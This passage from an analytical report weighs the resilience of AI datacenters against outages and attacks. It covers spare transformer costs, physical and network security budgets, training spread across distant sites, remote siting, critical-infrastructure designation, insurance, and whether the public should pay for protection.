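| Dispersal over several sites | Loss of one site or region | More network links, permits and guards | Anything from a saving to well over a year |

### What a spare transformer is worth

Epoch AI's 2025 figure for the hardware in a 1 GW site is $30 billion. An owner that writes this off over five years loses $6 billion of value a year, or $3 billion in six idle months. At current prices, the six-month loss would be $2.6 billion, or about $4 billion including the building and other fixed costs.

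Manufacturers usually price large transformers order by order, so there is no standard price to compare with this loss. Power Magazine reports that the unit price of power transformers has increased 77% since 2019, while the Congressional Research Service (2026) puts the rise between 2020 and 2024 at roughly 40% after inflation. The two figures are fairly consistent, because consumer prices rose by about a quarter between 2019 and 2025.

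Suppose a site keeps five spares at $20 million each, including delivery and storage, which is probably an overestimate. Together they cost $100 million, a thirtieth of the loss from a six-month outage. Spread over 15 years at 8% interest, that is about $12 million a year. The spares would pay for themselves if they prevented one such outage every 250 years, or one every 50 years if they cost five times as much.

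The calculation assumes that the whole site stops and that only the transformers are missing. Losing one of several transformers often idles only part of a site, and spares don't help if a fire also destroys the servers. But the wait for a replacement could be much longer than six months, up to four years for high-capacity units, according to ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026). An owner facing so long a wait would probably move its servers to another building with power.

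### Why companies may still hold too few

While transformers are scarce, the main cost of keeping a spare is the delay to the datacenter capacity it could have powered. Opening 100 MW three months sooner earns the owner about $178 million by the Carnegie estimate, nearly nine times the transformer's assumed price. A company that keeps the transformer in storage gives up that gain to guard against an outage that will probably never happen. Using every transformer for new sites can therefore be more profitable, even though spares look very cheap.

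This competition is likely to continue. The research firm Wood Mackenzie forecasts that datacenters will make up 40% of the US market for power equipment by 2030, up from less than 2% at the start of the decade (E&E News, *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*). Owners don't pay for most of the harm that an outage causes their customers, which gives them another reason to hold too few spares.

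Standardized designs reduce the number of spares a company needs. Suppose ten sites each have a 2% chance a year of needing a replacement transformer. If every site uses a different design, the company needs ten spares to cover them all. If they all use the same design, two shared spares are enough in all but about one year in 1,000. This assumes the failures are independent, so a coordinated attack on several sites could still use up the stock.

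US utilities already share spare equipment through two industry programs. According to the Climate Leadership Council's *The Next Project Vault Should Protect America’s Power Grid*, these programs mainly serve large utilities and transmission owners and largely leave out commercial and industrial customers. A datacenter that owns its substation may therefore be unable to use them. The council, an advocacy group, wants a larger national reserve.

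A reserve of large transformers would compete with new projects for the same factory output, at least at first. In 2023, utilities told Congress's audit office, GAO, that supply problems were their most pressing difficulty in keeping enough of them. Utility Dive describes a proposal for a "virtual reserve" that might avoid making the shortage worse. The federal government would support demand for transformers, much as farm programs support crop prices, so manufacturers would have less reason to fear that new factories would stand idle after the datacenter boom. If the government bought any transformers, it would probably sell them when market prices were high.

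The US government has begun to treat the shortage as a security problem. On April 20, 2026, the president determined that supply chains for grid equipment are essential to national defense (Department of Energy, 2026). The determination alone won't increase the supply of transformers, and new factories will take years to open.

### A second power supply, better fences and separate networks

Companies that buy an on-site power plant to avoid waiting for the grid can keep it after the connection arrives. This gives them a second supply for little extra money and no lost time, whereas a plant bought only as a backup is expensive. The two supplies are more resilient if they share as little equipment as possible, because a fault in a shared substation can disable both.

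Dunton (2025), writing for the Security Industry Association, estimates that physical protection gets 5% or less of the construction budget at many datacenters, and sometimes under 1% for major companies building at scale. She says developers often cut it late in the design to save money. The association represents companies that sell security equipment, so it has an interest in higher budgets. A low share can also reflect scale rather than neglect, because a fence around a large campus costs less per megawatt than one around a small site.

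If the budget covers the $12 billion that a gigawatt site costs without its servers, raising the share from 1% to 5% adds $480 million. The extra spending is worthwhile for the owner if it has at least a 16% chance of preventing a six-month outage over the site's life. Owners should probably start with the cheap fixes that Gladstone AI recommended. No realistic budget would make an ordinary datacenter safe from ballistic missiles.

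Separate control networks are better value. The equipment that runs the pumps, chillers and switchgear needs some outside connection, if only for maintenance, but it doesn't have to share a network with office computers or customers. Separation makes it harder for an intruder to get from a stolen email account to the cooling system. Mondaq's *Why Data Centers Are High-value Targets For Cyber Attacks* also recommends continuous monitoring, tested backups and a plan for keeping a minimum service running during an attack. Staff who can operate equipment by hand are another safeguard, as they were in Ukraine in 2015. These measures don't stop an insider who already has access to the controls.

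### Reserve capacity without idle servers

Keeping a gigawatt of servers idle as a reserve costs about $7.9 billion a year. A six-month outage at a gigawatt site wastes half that amount in fixed costs, so the reserve would lose money even if it prevented one such outage every year. It could only make sense if the lost revenue or the harm to the public from an outage were much larger than the wasted fixed costs.

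Running research that can stop at short notice is a cheaper way to keep chips in reserve than leaving them idle, because a company loses research time only when it needs the capacity. To prepare, the company can decide which experiments to interrupt, store its customers' data at a second site, and test its models on the chips there. A government could protect hospitals and emergency services in a similar way by paying cloud providers for a contractual right to displace less urgent work.

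FedRAMP, the security program for cloud services that federal agencies use, already requires providers of the most critical services to have enough redundancy to meet set recovery goals. *Securing the Stack*, a June 2026 report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, points out that this requirement doesn't extend to commercial AI datacenters, so privately run infrastructure that depends on them can remain exposed.

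The American Security Project calls for at least $500 billion of additional investment in AI compute by 2030 and $2 billion in cyber and physical defenses. The first figure is based on a study by the consultancy Bain and the second on a commercial guide to datacenter costs, so neither is a careful estimate of what resilience requires. At current prices, as estimated by Epoch AI, $500 billion would buy about 13 GW of IT power. This would add no spare capacity for an emergency if customers used all of it as soon as it opened.

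### What training across distant sites can do

Dispersing inference across datacenters is straightforward. Training is harder to disperse, but several companies have done it. Google trained its largest Gemini model of 2023 across several datacenters, and Microsoft has built a dedicated fiber network to link its Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model using machines on three continents. These examples show that a model can be trained across distant sites, but not that a frontier run would survive the loss of one.

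How much the sites must communicate depends on how a company divides the work. If it splits one copy of the model between sites, they have to exchange intermediate results many times during each step. Giving each site a full copy of the model, as Meta does with its groups of GPUs, is much easier because the sites exchange only updates. But each site then needs enough chips to hold and train the whole model.

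Take a model with 2 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, an update is 4 terabytes. Suppose there are two sites, each step takes 20 seconds, and the company is willing to spend 5% as much time waiting for updates as calculating:

| How often the sites exchange updates | Data each site sends | Connection needed |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 4 terabytes every 20 seconds | 32 terabits per second |
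| After every 100 steps | 4 terabytes every 33 minutes | 320 gigabits per second |

The faster connection would need dedicated long-distance fibers and expensive equipment at both ends, though a large company could afford it. The slower one is only about three times as fast as the 100-gigabit link in the earlier checkpoint example. Sending updates while the chips keep working would further reduce the bandwidth needed. The distance adds only milliseconds of delay.

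The saving could reduce training quality. Between exchanges, the copies of the model drift apart, so each calculation may contribute less to the final result. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo avoided most of this loss, but only with small models, and the loss could be larger in a frontier model. In a run that costs billions of dollars, even 5% more training would be expensive.

Spreading capacity across several sites can also save time. A developer that can't get 1 GW in one place may find 200 MW in each of five places, some with spare capacity at an existing substation. Power shortages may therefore push even companies that care only about speed toward a more resilient layout.

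### More sites to defend

Ten small sites may lose capacity more often than one large site, but they lose less each time. Suppose every site, large or small, has a 2% chance of being successfully attacked each year, and the attacks are independent. The chance that at least one of the ten small sites goes down in a year is about 18%, compared with 2% for the single large site. The expected loss of capacity is the same, but each successful attack on a small site removes only a tenth of the total capacity, and losing half in one year is extremely unlikely.

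Dispersal is a clear improvement for a company that wants to keep serving customers. But for an ordinary training run that needs all ten sites, the risk of being stopped rises from 2% to 18%, because a successful attack on any one site is enough. Training benefits from dispersal only if the run can continue after losing a site, which is why methods like Google's matter.

Each extra copy of the model also gives thieves another chance to steal it, and each site needs its own guards. If a company spreads the same security budget across ten sites and the annual risk at each rises to 4%, the chance of at least one successful attack that year reaches 34% and the expected loss of capacity doubles.

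The sites also need to be far enough apart, and on separate power lines and gas pipelines, so that they don't fail together as Amazon's zones in the Gulf did. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that Amazon's advice to move work out of the region undermines the case for keeping all of a country's data at home. It cites Estonia's data embassy, which holds government data abroad. Other countries' laws may not let essential services move so easily.

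Building abroad can be slow. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. If delay costs as much in Germany as in the United States, the extra 18 months there would cost a company roughly $800 million for every 100 MW, which companies will seldom pay for resilience alone.

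### The case for building away from cities

DatacenterDynamics reports that the original paper on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction recommends remote sites because an attack there would harm fewer bystanders. An attack on a remote site's power supply would probably also cut off far fewer households than the attack in Berlin did.

Companies are already building some training datacenters in remote areas, for reasons other than resilience. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) describes new sites in Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming that are closer to power plants and farther from cities whose grids they might strain. A remote site can also have room for a wider security perimeter. Where power is available, it may open sooner than a site near a city.

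A remote site may depend on a single long power line or pipeline, and repair crews take longer to reach it. There may also be few local police. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion article in Police1, argues that operators should help local departments plan and train before an emergency. Staffing is also difficult, because few leading AI engineers would move to the desert to work beside a secure datacenter.

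Remoteness gives little protection against long-range weapons. Police1 cites a Reuters report that a Ukrainian drone strike on October 8 caused a fire and halted operations at a Yandex datacenter in Sasovo, a small Russian town. The site housed two of the company's AI supercomputers. A remote location could also make an attack more likely, because the attacker would have less reason to fear killing civilians. That is a drawback for the owner, though it may suit people who want threats of sabotage to be credible.

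### What governments and standards groups have proposed

The United States recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and water. Datacenters have no sector of their own and fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the sectors, mainly through voluntary partnerships.

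The American Security Project recommends making AI datacenters the seventeenth US critical infrastructure sector. CISA would publish minimum cybersecurity standards for them, designated sites would have to report incidents, and a permanent body would coordinate the agencies responsible for datacenters, power, water and communications. Companies now seldom report physical break-ins, so nobody knows how common they are. Mandatory reporting would help correct that and should have little effect on construction.

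Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a broader sector that also includes AI models and chips. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that critical infrastructure status gives companies access to federal help, often free, such as threat intelligence and incident response. Former officials quoted in the article expect leading AI companies to get the status eventually, but one predicts that agencies will fight over jurisdiction, and another says some existing sectors work much better than others.

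At a House hearing in April 2026, several witnesses supported a separate sector for datacenters, which the United Kingdom already has, according to CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers*. One witness, retired admiral Mark Montgomery, suggested combining datacenters with cloud providers. But Montgomery (2026) also wrote in his testimony that 40% of posts in CISA's key mission areas were vacant, and that the White House had proposed cutting the agency's budget by another $707 million. A new sector would achieve little if CISA lacked the staff to work with it.

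CISA may be able to protect the largest AI sites without a new critical infrastructure sector. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency is shifting its focus from whole sectors to the individual assets that adversaries are most likely to target. That approach makes sense for AI because a few campuses have a large share of the capacity.

The Security Level 5 Task Force, about 40 people from across the industry, has a more demanding goal. It wants US AI companies to be able, within three years, to defend themselves if they choose against a state that makes them a priority target, according to *Security*, a talk by its co-leader (Thiergart, 2025). The levels come from a RAND report on preventing the theft of AI models. Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most leading companies were somewhere between levels 2 and 3. Level 5 would also protect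 against sabotage, even if it is too subtle for staff to notice.

Stronger security could slow AI companies considerably. Level 5 security may require them to cut systems off from outside networks and to treat their own AI models as possible insider threats. Thiergart says that restricting information as tightly as secret government programs do would make research too slow, and that government security clearances take too long. She suggests rewarding secure companies with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. If these rewards let a site open sooner, they could offset some of the lost time, though exemptions might increase local opposition.

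The UAE's idea of spreading its planned AI campus across the country would make the campus harder to disable all at once, but it would also give air defenses more places to cover. RUSI says governments must also decide whether to require physical protection at foreign-owned datacenters, and what the owners should do in return.

Insurance could affect these decisions as much as regulation could. After the war began, the price of $100 million of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold to $5 million, according to one estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They assume that a typical project would pay less, between 0.5% and 1% of its capital cost each year. At that rate, a 1 GW site that costs $38 billion would pay $190 million to $380 million a year.

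### Should the public pay for protection?

Publicly funded protection can amount to a subsidy for AI companies. They choose where to build and keep the profits, so if taxpayers pay for their guards, spare parts or war insurance, they have less reason to avoid dangerous places. This objection is strongest for protection that owners can buy themselves. For example, a company that could lose $3 billion in an outage shouldn't need public money for a $100 million stock of transformers.

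When a datacenter fails, much of the harm falls on people other than its owner. An internal fault at Amazon's cloud division in October 2025 disrupted banks, airlines and phone companies. Montgomery notes that it may have cost the world economy billions of dollars in less than a day. An owner that considers only its own losses will buy too little protection. Companies also can't run national air defenses or collect intelligence on foreign hackers, so governments have to provide some of the protection.

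This is a good reason for public involvement but not necessarily for public spending. Governments could require owners to hold spares, report attacks, contribute to the cost of local policing and give essential services priority in an emergency. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against tax cuts and energy subsidies for such a profitable industry, and suggest offering faster approval in return for commitments such as investment in the grid. Those commitments could also include security measures. An approval that opens a 1 GW site three months sooner is worth about $1.8 billion to its owner, which is more than enough to pay for the spare transformers and stronger physical protection.
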